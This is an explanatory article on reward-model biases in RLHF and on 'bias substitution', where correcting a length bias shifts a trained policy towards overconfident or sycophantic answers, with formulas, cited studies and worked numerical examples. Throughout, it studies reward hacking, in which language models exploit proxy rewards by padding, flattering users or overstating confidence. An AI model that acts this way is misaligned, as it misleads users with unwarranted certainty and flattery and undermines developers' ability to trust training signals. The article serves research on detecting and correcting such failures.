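# Bias substitution in reward optimisation: how suppressing one rewarded feature can shift a policy onto another

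## What is a reward model, and what is a bias in one?

Bias substitution is a possible side effect of correcting the score that developers use to train a language model. The score usually comes from a second model, the reward model, and reward models tend to give extra credit for superficial features of a response, such as its length. Correcting for one of these features can change another in the trained model's responses, and sometimes makes the answers worse overall. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues named the effect in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) and reported training runs that show it. When they penalised a small language model for long responses, its responses became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence in its answers and got fewer open-ended factual questions right.

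The penalty depended on length alone. To explain how confidence could change anyway, one has to start with where the score comes from.

### How comparisons become a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps (Lambert, 2026). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling its responses, scoring each with the reward model and making high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers use RLHF for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, where they have no answer key.

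They rely on comparisons because people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one. The usual way to turn such choices into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The model gives the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B as

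P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))].

If A scores one point above B, the predicted chance that the judge picks A is 73 per cent. A two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. The reward model is often a copy of the instruction-following model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

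The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If every response to a prompt gets five extra points, the factor exp(5) appears in the numerator and in both terms of the denominator, so it cancels. Adding five points to every response to a question about sleep and subtracting three from every response to a question about tax would leave every predicted choice the same. Comparisons therefore fix a reward only up to a separate shift for each prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

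Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this freedom is harmless for training, since rewards that differ only by such a shift lead to the same optimal policy. A more serious ambiguity arises when the better answers in the preference data also tend to be longer. A reward for thoroughness and a reward for word count will then explain the choices about equally well, and the data may not contain the comparisons that would separate them. Lamparth and colleagues build on the point that preference data can leave a superficial feature indistinguishable from one that matters.

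### What optimisation does with the score

In this setting, researchers call the language model in training the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training starts from a *reference policy*, π₀, and the standard objective rewards high scores while charging for distance from that starting point. For each prompt, training maximises

(average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

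KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that were rare under π₀. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the responses.

The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

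πᵦ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve the formula for r and substitute it into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ πᵦ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals πᵦ.

β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the reference policy, and so how much a given difference in reward changes the trained model. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a short one with reference probability 0.8 and a long one with 0.2, and the reward model scores the long one a single point higher. The long answer's optimal probability is only 0.22 at β = 10, but it is 0.40 at β = 1 and above 0.999 at β = 0.1. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving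 β, so the scale of the rewards matters, although adding a constant to all of them changes nothing.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text, so developers approach the optimum by sampling. Early RLHF mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each an "advantage", which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines as the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, again with a KL penalty. Subtracting the mean removes any shift in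 reward that depends only on the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall scale of the rewards. The closed form keeps that scale, so it is an idealisation of GRPO.

Best-of-N selection draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared this method with reinforcement learning in a synthetic setting where a "gold" reward model replaced human judges. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence to achieve the same amount of optimisation, but the relation between the optimised score and the gold score was similar for both methods. Best-of-N can therefore serve as a first test of how a reward model will behave under optimisation, without training a policy.

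### True reward, proxy reward and spurious features

The *true reward* is the quality the designers want, which they cannot measure directly at scale. The *proxy reward* is the score they optimise instead. A *feature* is any attribute of a response that can be expressed as a number, such as its number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or how confident its wording is.

A feature can correlate with quality without affecting it. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature *spurious* on a given dataset if the expected true reward does not change with it once the prompt and the other listed features are held fixed. For example, two answers may contain the same correct facts, with one padded by restatements. If the padding neither helps nor hurts the reader, length is spurious. This classification depends on which features are listed. If completeness is not listed, longer answers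 may look better because they are more complete, and length then counts as relevant. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their classification as conservative, because it will miss some cases of substitution rather than falsely identify them.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) defines a bias in a reward model as a consistent and undesirable preference. Such preferences are known to produce problems such as sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions) and answers that are more convincing without being more accurate. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) describes length bias as conflating verbosity with quality.

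When optimisation turns such a fault into bad behaviour, the result is usually called *reward hacking*. Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, first defined it formally, as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They also defined a proxy as safe if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this is almost never the case, since one of the two rewards would have to be constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a threshold for "poor performance" by defining reward hacking as occurring when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from.

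### Length in early RLHF

Length is the bias that has been documented the longest. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (questions with long answers, judged by people), RLCD (dialogues with synthetic preferences) and Stack (technical questions, ranked by upvotes). They sorted responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. The rest of the gain came from moving to longer bins. They also ran PPO with the reward model replaced by a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The win rates below are against the model before PPO.

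| Dataset | Mean tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, standard PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer responses. Length seems to account for less of the increase on Stack, partly because responses there were already close to the length limit.

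The win rates come from language models simulating human judges, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may favour length themselves. Such a bias cannot fully explain the results, because training on length alone gave shorter responses that won more often than the longest of eight samples from the untrained WebGPT model. The trained model's responses had 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of the time, compared with 141 tokens and 48 per cent for the longest samples. Training on length had evidently changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suspect this is because the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the model writes longer responses by adding more descriptive text.

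In the preference data, judges chose the longer response in only 56 to 63 per cent of pairs, yet the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt was between 0.55 and 0.72. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often removed the correlation on two datasets but left it at 0.62 on RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues also tried a length penalty. On WebGPT and Stack, training with it failed to converge. On RLCD, it cut responses from 94 tokens to 72, and the resulting model won only 44 per cent of comparisons with standard PPO. They reported length, reward and win rate for each such change to PPO. If the penalty had made the model more overconfident, the only possible sign in those figures would have been a lower win rate, which would not have identified the cause.

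These results come from 2023 models, and the percentages should not be applied to current systems. But the problem remains. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes "persistent biases" in language reward models, and Lambert still lists length bias among the unexpected difficulties of RLHF.

### How substitution differs from over-optimisation

The familiar way for a proxy to fail is over-optimisation. As developers optimise a fixed proxy harder, true reward rises at first, then flattens or falls. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, gold reward, which stood in for true reward, grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence before it turned down. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward.

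Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the ceiling to the amount of preference data. In their model, where true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gain over the reference policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), further optimisation has no information left to use and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data helps slowly: unless p is tiny, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 lifts the ceiling by only about a tenth. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, a law of this shape explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance.

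All of this work varies the amount of optimisation against a fixed proxy. In bias substitution, developers know that the proxy over-rewards length, so they edit it to reward length less and optimise the edited version with the same β. The comparison is between the policies trained with and without the edit, and according to Lamparth and colleagues the failure can appear even when optimisation is moderate. Stopping earlier would shrink every shift, including the one the developers wanted, without changing which features the edited proxy rewards.

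*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gave an early hint that correcting for a bias and preventing over-optimisation are separate problems. It studied methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The study did not trace the over-optimisation to another feature, so its results are at most consistent with substitution.

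Bias substitution is less distinct from reward hacking than its new name suggests. An edited proxy is still a proxy, so if optimising it drives true reward below the reference policy's level, the definition in *Correlated Proxies* already covers the case. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the older definitions apply to one proxy at a time, and so cannot distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it makes substitution a claim about how two trained policies compare, and the mechanism is older than the name. Lamparth and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found residual hacking after a length penalty but did not call it bias substitution.

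The term dates from May 2026, when Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein, Andreas Haupt and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University and Marcel Hussing of the University of Pennsylvania released the first version of their paper, *Reward Bias Substitution*. An earlier abstract says that corrections "rotate" optimisation pressure onto correlated proxies and calls the result "a failure mode". The latest version uses "redirect" and calls the result "a new type of reward hacking". The full definition requires both that the correction shifts the optimised policy on another spurious feature and that true reward fails to improve. If true reward rises despite such a shift, Lamparth and colleagues call the outcome a contaminated success. A clean success raises true reward without shifting another spurious feature, and an overcorrection lowers true reward without such a shift.

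## Which reward features occur together?

A length penalty can change how confident a model's responses sound only if length and confidence vary together in the responses it writes. If the reward model also scores confident wording higher, nothing in the corrected reward discourages a shift towards it. Studying these shifts therefore requires measuring which superficial features current reward models respond to and which of those features occur together in responses to the same prompt.

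### Biases in five reward models

Fein and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *Reward Bias Substitution*, made the broadest measurements, testing five openly available reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training recipe but start from different language models. The fourth comes from AllenAI. The fifth, built on a model called DeBERTa, dates from 2023 and is an older point of comparison. When they wrote, Skywork-Llama-8B led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Lamparth and colleagues also used it as the reward model in their training runs with a length penalty.

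Fein and colleagues tested for length bias using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They had a small Llama model solve each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words while keeping the answers. A reward model without length bias should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether it sees the original or the expanded version of the correct solution.

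The DeBERTa model shows the familiar bias, mostly picking the longer text. It was at chance when the two solutions were of similar length, but picked the correct one 84 per cent of the time once it was padded. The four newer models favour shorter text. Padding the correct solution lowered their accuracy by between 7.5 and 25 percentage points, and the AllenAI model then ranked the shorter solution first in 44 per cent of pairs. Even if a rambling solution deserves a lower score than a tidy one, the shorter solution here was wrong. Fein and colleagues trace the newer models' bias to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for verbosity.

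| Reward model | Correct solution ranked first, normal length | Correct solution ranked first, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
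| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |

The hedging column comes from four sets of questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models ranked it above a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When both answers were wrong, the hedged one should have scored higher because it at least admits uncertainty. Skywork-Llama-8B scored it higher in only 0.7 to 10 per cent of cases, depending on the question set. The one exception to the general pattern was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63 per cent of the time.

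Length is unlikely to be the main reason hedged answers score lower, though the hedge's seven extra words could explain some of the drop. Adding about 300 words lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's score by 7.5 points in the mathematics test, while adding the seven-word hedge lowered it by 27. The DeBERTa model, which gives longer text higher scores, also gave hedged answers lower scores.

The sycophancy test added a line to the prompt suggesting an answer from the user. It used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion was a clear error. All five models made this error often, but the rate depended heavily on the task. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it was 12 per cent on PlausibleQA and 51 per cent on multiple-choice mathematics.

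Answer order also affected accuracy. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D on the mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 28 points for the DeBERTa model and 8 to 17 points for the others. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the newer models varied by only 1 to 5 points. When the options were listed in running text, the DeBERTa model did better with the correct one last, while the newer models generally did better with it first.

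The last bias concerns the style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses to real user prompts, Fein and colleagues calculated the probability that each of ten language models assigned to the text, relative to the median of the other nine. They then correlated this relative probability with the reward. The average correlation was weak, about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4 to 16 per cent of the variance in reward ranks.

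### Correlation across prompts and within one prompt

The four newer reward models appear to penalise length in the mathematics test, but their scores on RewardBench 2 rise with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The results differ partly because padding adds words without content, whereas a naturally longer response often contains more content. The RewardBench 2 correlations also pool responses to many different prompts, so they partly reflect which prompts tend to get long responses.

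Length and reward can be strongly correlated across requests even when the shorter response to each request scores higher. Suppose a request for a capital city gets a 10-word response that scores 2 and a 20-word response that scores 1. A request to explain how a bill becomes law gets a 200-word response that scores 6 and a 300-word response that scores 5. Across all four responses, the correlation between length and reward is 0.87.

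The general rule is that the covariance of a feature f with the reward r splits into two parts:

Cov(f, r) = average over prompts of Cov(f, r | x) + Cov(f̄(x), r̄(x)),

where f̄(x) and r̄(x) are the average feature and average reward for prompt x. The first part compares responses to the same prompt and the second compares prompts.

Training responds to the first part. A policy cannot choose which prompts it receives. It can only move probability between responses to the prompt it has. The closed form of the optimal policy makes this precise. When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and substituting this into the formula gives

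average of f after training − average of f before ≈ Cov(f, r | x) / β

for each prompt, with the covariance taken over the reference policy's own responses. If the reward includes a term for length, any feature that covaries with length among those responses will shift too, in a direction that depends on the sign of the covariance. GRPO and best-of-N selection likewise compare responses to a single prompt.

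Lamparth and colleagues make this distinction in their measure of *reliance*, the weight of a feature in the best linear approximation of the proxy reward on a given dataset. The plain version pools all responses. A centred version first subtracts each prompt's average from the reward and from every feature. If a feature has a large plain weight and a small centred one, the apparent bias lies mostly in differences between prompts, which the policy cannot exploit. Lamparth and colleagues expect the two weights to differ for length in particular, because difficult prompts tend to draw long responses.

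The correlation between reward and length can be larger when pooled across prompts than within them. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, Lamparth and colleagues report a pooled correlation of 0.32 in absolute value, averaged over five reward models. Fein and colleagues scored 64 candidate responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and found an average within-prompt correlation of 0.10. On GSM8K it was 0.08. The comparison is rough, since the two sets of responses may differ, and averages of absolute values don't show the direction of the bias. Still, 0.10 is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured within prompts on reward models from 2023.

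The tests of length, hedging, sycophancy and answer order all hold the question fixed, so they measure the kind of preference that training can exploit. However, researchers constructed the responses, which may contain features the policy rarely produces. If a reward model strongly penalises a hedge that the policy almost never writes, the penalty will have little effect. The style correlations are pooled over prompts, so they are weaker evidence of what a policy would learn.

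### Do reward models favour high confidence scores?

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested stated confidence while keeping response length almost constant. They took pairs of responses from the original RewardBench, with one response in each pair known to be better, and added an instruction to state a confidence score from 0 to 10. They appended a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) score to each response. In two of the comparisons, the responses were identical apart from the score. In another, the worse response had the high score and the better one had the low score.

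The test used ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained directly on preferences, whose implied reward can be calculated. Both consistently rated a response higher with a high confidence score attached than with a low one, whether it was the better or the worse response of its pair. When the worse response carried the high confidence score, both models ranked it first much more often than when there were no confidence scores.

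This finding needs some qualification for newer reward models. Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high" and checked whether a reward model gave the highest score to the "high" label more often on questions it got right. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for the AllenAI model and close to zero for the DeBERTa model. For the two strongest models, the preferred label carries a little information about correctness.

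Leng and colleagues also trained policies, so their results can show whether the bias carries over. They trained Llama-3-8B with PPO on ordinary prompts, then again with a confidence score requested in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, using the same uncorrected reward model both times. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on six question sets, each answered with and without step-by-step reasoning. The error was higher in the second run in nine of the twelve comparisons. On CommonsenseQA with reasoning, for example, it rose from 0.18 to 0.27.

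For Llama-3-8B, calibration error was lower after ordinary PPO than before it in nine of the twelve comparisons in Leng and colleagues' table, although their summary says that PPO worsened calibration. Accuracy usually rose as well, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in a model that is already overconfident. The reward model's bias seems to matter most when the training prompts lead the policy to state its confidence.

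They proposed two corrections. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on copies of the same response with different confidence scores, so that it learns to score high confidence above low confidence on better responses and the reverse on worse ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward r̂ for what remains, and compares this with a running average m of recent rewards. The policy then receives

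r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above the running average and states a confidence of 0.9 gains 0.8 points. One that scores a point below the average with the same confidence loses 0.8. Neither method needs an answer key, but both take the reward model's own judgement as the measure of a good response, so they inherit its other biases.

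When Llama-3-8B reasoned step by step on GSM8K, PPO-M reduced calibration error by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with standard PPO. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, barely changed, at 8.00 for standard PPO, 8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C.

Calibration error can fall without confidence scores getting better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On CommonsenseQA without reasoning, PPO-C cut the error from 0.17 to 0.05, but the probability that a correct answer had a higher confidence score than an incorrect one stayed at 0.58, where guessing would give 0.5. The model had mainly become less confident on all answers. These corrections also target a single feature, and the main results cover calibration, accuracy and chat quality but not response length.

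### Why a shorter response may sound more certain

Hedges and caveats make a response longer, so a per-word penalty lowers its reward. "The answer is Canberra" has four words, and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra" has eleven. Supporting facts, calculation steps and much of the other content in a response can raise the reward model's score, so cutting them reduces the length penalty but may also lower that score. If the reward model marks hedging down, cutting a hedge both reduces the penalty and raises the score.

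Lamparth and colleagues also argue that penalising length discourages hedging and that reward models score the result as confidence, citing earlier publications for both steps. The tests above directly support the second step. The first is plausible, but it depends on how length and confidence are related in the responses of the model being trained, and there are reasons to doubt that the relation always runs in the same direction.

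An unsure model may write more without hedging, for example by listing several candidate answers, restating the question or adding background. Length then increases with uncertainty, but the wording is not necessarily less confident, and cutting the extra text could remove a sign of doubt that a measure of hedging would miss. A model can also write more to argue for its answer. The longer response is then more assertive, so a length penalty would reduce expressed confidence.

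Length and caution could be correlated across questions even if they were unrelated among responses to any one question, because harder questions may draw responses that are both longer and more cautious. A better test would sample many responses to each question from the reference policy and correlate length with expressed confidence separately for each question. The hedging test of Fein and colleagues cannot do this, because their template adds seven words to every hedged response.

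### Length and agreement with the user

Lamparth and colleagues directly measured how sycophancy varies with response length. They analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, so a response that took the poster's side was probably flattery. Another language model labelled whether each response endorsed the poster.

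Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters (roughly twenty words) shorter after controlling for the model and the post (95 per cent confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). One likely reason is that telling people they behaved badly takes more explanation and tact than agreeing with them. If the same pattern holds in a policy's own responses, a length penalty would favour the flattering ones.

The result depends on how one measures sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues also asked the models separately for a binary verdict on who was at fault. With this measure, the difference in length was only 15 characters, with an interval from 30.3 characters shorter to 0.3 longer, so there was no reliable link between length and sycophancy. Length may be tied to how a response treats the author rather than to the judgement behind it. The labelling could also contribute, because the judge read the same text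 whose length was being compared, and a longer response has more room for a critical remark that would stop it from counting as an endorsement. The separate verdicts do not have this problem.

Controlling for the post makes this closer to a within-prompt comparison than most published correlations. It still averages over eight models, and one policy's samples for one prompt may vary differently. The evidence on reward models also concerns a different kind of agreement, because Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour responses that accept a user's wrong answer to a factual question, not responses that excuse a user's behaviour.

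## How does removing one feature shift the policy on another?

A correction to the reward can do exactly what developers want on their test data and still have a side effect on the policy. Suppose the corrected reward no longer depends on length but depends on every other feature as before. A policy trained on it can express more confidence than one trained on the original reward. Lamparth and colleagues show how this can happen in a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly.

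### Subtracting a feature from the reward

Developers test a reward model on *audit data*, a fixed set of prompts and responses. Call the reward r and take three features of a response: its length φ₁, its expressed confidence φ₂ and its quality φ₃. The reliance of the reward on these features is the set of weights for which

g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + g₃φ₃

comes closest to r on the audit data, judged by average squared error. The solution is the usual formula for linear regression:

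g = G⁻¹ E[φr], where G = E[φφᵀ].

Here E is an average over the audit data, φ is the column of three features, and G contains the average product of each pair of features. G has an inverse as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. In this approximation, each weight is the change in reward when its feature rises by one unit and the other two stay fixed.

To correct for length, developers can subtract its estimated contribution from every score:

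r′ = r − g₁φ₁.

Lamparth and colleagues use this projection as their standard example of a single-feature correction. The weights of the corrected reward are

g′ = G⁻¹ E[φr] − g₁ G⁻¹ E[φφ₁].

The first term is the old g. In the second, E[φφ₁] is the first column of G, and multiplying it by G⁻¹ gives (1, 0, 0). So g′ = (0, g₂, g₃). The weight on length becomes zero and the other weights do not change.

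A fixed penalty per token has the same form, except that developers choose the coefficient instead of estimating it. Other methods subtract a curve fitted to length, or remove a direction from the reward model's internal activations. These other methods may not bring the weight to exactly zero, even on the audit data.

Setting the weight on length to zero also does not necessarily make its correlation with the reward zero. The average product of length and the corrected reward is g₂G₁₂ + g₃G₁₃, which is zero only if the other features are unrelated to length or their contributions cancel. If longer responses hedge more and the reward model penalises hedging, longer responses can still score lower on average after the projection.

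### What the policy does with the corrected reward

We derive the policy's response for a single prompt. We measure each feature as its deviation from the reference policy's average, in units of its standard deviation under that policy. We assume that the three features are normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Because the features are standardised, the off-diagonal entries of Σ are the correlations ρ₁₂, ρ₁₃ and ρ₂₃. We also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights c₁, c₂ and c₃.

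The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), so its density is proportional to

exp(−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + cᵀφ/β).

Completing the square turns the exponent into −½(φ − Σc/β)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − Σc/β) plus a constant. This is again a normal distribution with covariance Σ, but its mean has moved from zero to

m = Σc/β.

The vector m is the *optimisation footprint*, the displacement of the policy's average features from those of the reference policy. For confidence, it equals

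m₂ = (c₂ + ρ₁₂c₁ + ρ₂₃c₃)/β.

The expression in brackets is the covariance between confidence and the reward under the reference policy. The earlier formula for weak optimisation, in which a feature shifts by its covariance with the reward divided by β, is therefore exact in this model at any strength of optimisation.

Now remove a weight a from length. Only c₁ changes, so average confidence changes by

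−ρ₁₂ a/β.

The size of the shift depends on how much weight the correction removes from length, how closely length and confidence vary together in the reference policy's responses, and how strongly training penalises moving away from that policy. The weight on confidence, c₂, does not appear in the expression.

Lamparth and colleagues use the model to prove that such outcomes are possible, and say they do not intend it as an empirical description of RLHF. Real features are not normally distributed, and their correlations may change during training. The formula is more useful for predicting the direction of a shift than its size.

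### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative arithmetic based on the formulas above, not results from *Reward Bias Substitution*. Let the reward give a weight of 1 to each of length, confidence and quality, and let β = 4. Longer responses tend to be less confident (ρ₁₂ = −0.5) and somewhat better (ρ₁₃ = 0.3). Confidence and quality are uncorrelated (ρ₂₃ = 0). Training on the original reward moves the averages to

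- length: (1 − 0.5 + 0.3)/4 = 0.20
- confidence: (−0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.125
- quality: (0.3 + 1)/4 = 0.325.

Removing the weight on length and training again from the same reference policy gives

- length: (−0.5 + 0.3)/4 = −0.05
- confidence: 1/4 = 0.25
- quality: 1/4 = 0.25.

The correction has shortened the responses, and confidence is twice as far above the reference policy's average as it was before. (Quality has dropped because it was positively correlated with length.)

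Removing the length reward raises average confidence, even though the weight on confidence is unchanged. Under the original reward, the weight on confidence raised average confidence by 0.25, while the weight on length lowered it by 0.125 because longer responses tended to be more hedged. Without the length reward, average confidence rises by the full 0.25.

A policy can shift onto confidence without the reward model giving confidence more weight, though talk of "redirected" optimisation pressure can obscure this. When the reward is linear in the listed features, a regression recovers the same weights on any dataset, including the trained policy's own responses. Lamparth and colleagues expect that in their training runs such a regression, controlling for length, would confirm that the policy had shifted onto confidence. It could establish that the reward model rewards confidence, but finding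 no increase in that weight after the correction would not rule out substitution.

Average length ends up slightly below the reference policy's level, although the corrected reward has no term for length, because confident responses tend to be short and the reward still favours confidence. Developers would have to subtract only 0.8 from the original length weight of 1 to keep average length at the reference level. The remaining 0.2 offsets the indirect effects of confidence and quality on length. Average length is then exactly zero, the reference level, and average confidence is 0.225, so most of the rise in confidence remains.

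### The sign of the correlation

If longer responses tend to be more confident, removing the length reward lowers average confidence instead of raising it. With ρ₁₂ = +0.5 and everything else unchanged, the original reward moves average confidence to 0.375, because the rewards for length and confidence both raise it. Removing the length reward then lowers it to 0.25, the same level as in the first example, because length no longer contributes to the average once its weight is zero.

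The definition in *Reward Bias Substitution* counts any non-zero change in another spurious feature as redirection, in either direction. If true reward does not improve, the outcome therefore counts as bias substitution even when the second bias has become smaller. Developers would probably welcome a smaller second bias, because the policy has then moved closer to the reference policy on both features.

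To check their algebra, Lamparth and colleagues simulated 100,000 preference comparisons and fitted a reward model to them, repeating this 50 times for each of eight settings. The reward included a squared-length term, which in most settings made the shifts 25 per cent larger than in the linear model without changing their direction. Measured and predicted shifts in the second feature agreed to within 0.0005. Lamparth and colleagues classified three of the eight settings as bias substitution, and in all three the second feature fell towards the reference policy's average. Any loss of true reward in those three settings came from the correlation between length and quality.

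The simulation confirms the formulas for a fitted reward of the right mathematical form, but it does not show a policy exchanging one exaggerated feature for another. This stronger kind of substitution is the kind that matters when a policy becomes overconfident after a length penalty. Showing it requires knowing both how far the second feature moved and whether it moved away from the reference policy's average or back towards it.

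### Rescaling the remaining weights

When length and confidence are uncorrelated, the linear model predicts that removing length will not change confidence if β stays the same. But removing length also changes the scale of the reward, and restoring that scale can shift confidence even without a correlation.

If a reward has three uncorrelated features (length, confidence and quality), each with a weight of 1, its average square is 3 before the correction for length and 2 after it. Restoring the original scale requires multiplying the corrected reward by √(3/2), or about 1.22, which increases the weights on confidence and quality by 22 per cent. At β = 4, average confidence rises from 0.25 to 0.31, even though confidence is uncorrelated with length.

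For correlated features, the average square of the corrected reward is

E[r′²] = E[r²] − g₁ [g₁G₁₁ + 2(g₂G₁₂ + g₃G₁₃)].

In the worked example, the expression in square brackets is 1 + 2(−0.5 + 0.3) = 0.6 when the audit data are drawn from the reference policy. The average square falls from 2.6 to 2.0, and restoring it to 2.6 multiplies the remaining weights by 1.14. Average confidence then rises to 0.285 instead of 0.25.

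Removing a feature can also make the reward larger if that feature was partly cancelling the others. Lamparth and colleagues give an example with weights of 0.5, 1 and 1, in which the first feature correlates at −0.6 and −0.4 with the other two. Removing it raises the reward's average square from 1.25 to 2. Restoring the original scale would shrink the remaining weights by about a fifth.

Scaling up the reward has the same effect as lowering β. In the worked example, training on the plain corrected reward at β = 4 therefore gives the same policy as training on its rescaled version at β = 4.56. The correction leaves the nominal β unchanged but makes the KL penalty heavier relative to the reward.

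Lamparth and colleagues recommend a normalised projection that restores the reward's original scale, to separate this effect from a change in the balance between features. But normalising can also shift the policy. In the uncorrelated case, it raises confidence, which the plain projection leaves unchanged. Reporting results for both projections would show how much of a shift depends on scale.

Common training procedures also rescale rewards. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation as changing the effective temperature, which β sets here. Some versions of PPO standardise rewards across a batch. In both cases, the effective penalty on departing from the reference policy is roughly β times the standard deviation of the reward. If a correction reduces the spread of rewards, this penalty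 shrinks and the features that are still rewarded have a larger effect on the policy.

Developers may instead fix how far the policy can move. Lambert describes research on how best to use a "KL budget", a limited distance from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. If a corrected reward would move the policy less, this procedure lowers β until the policy moves as far as before.

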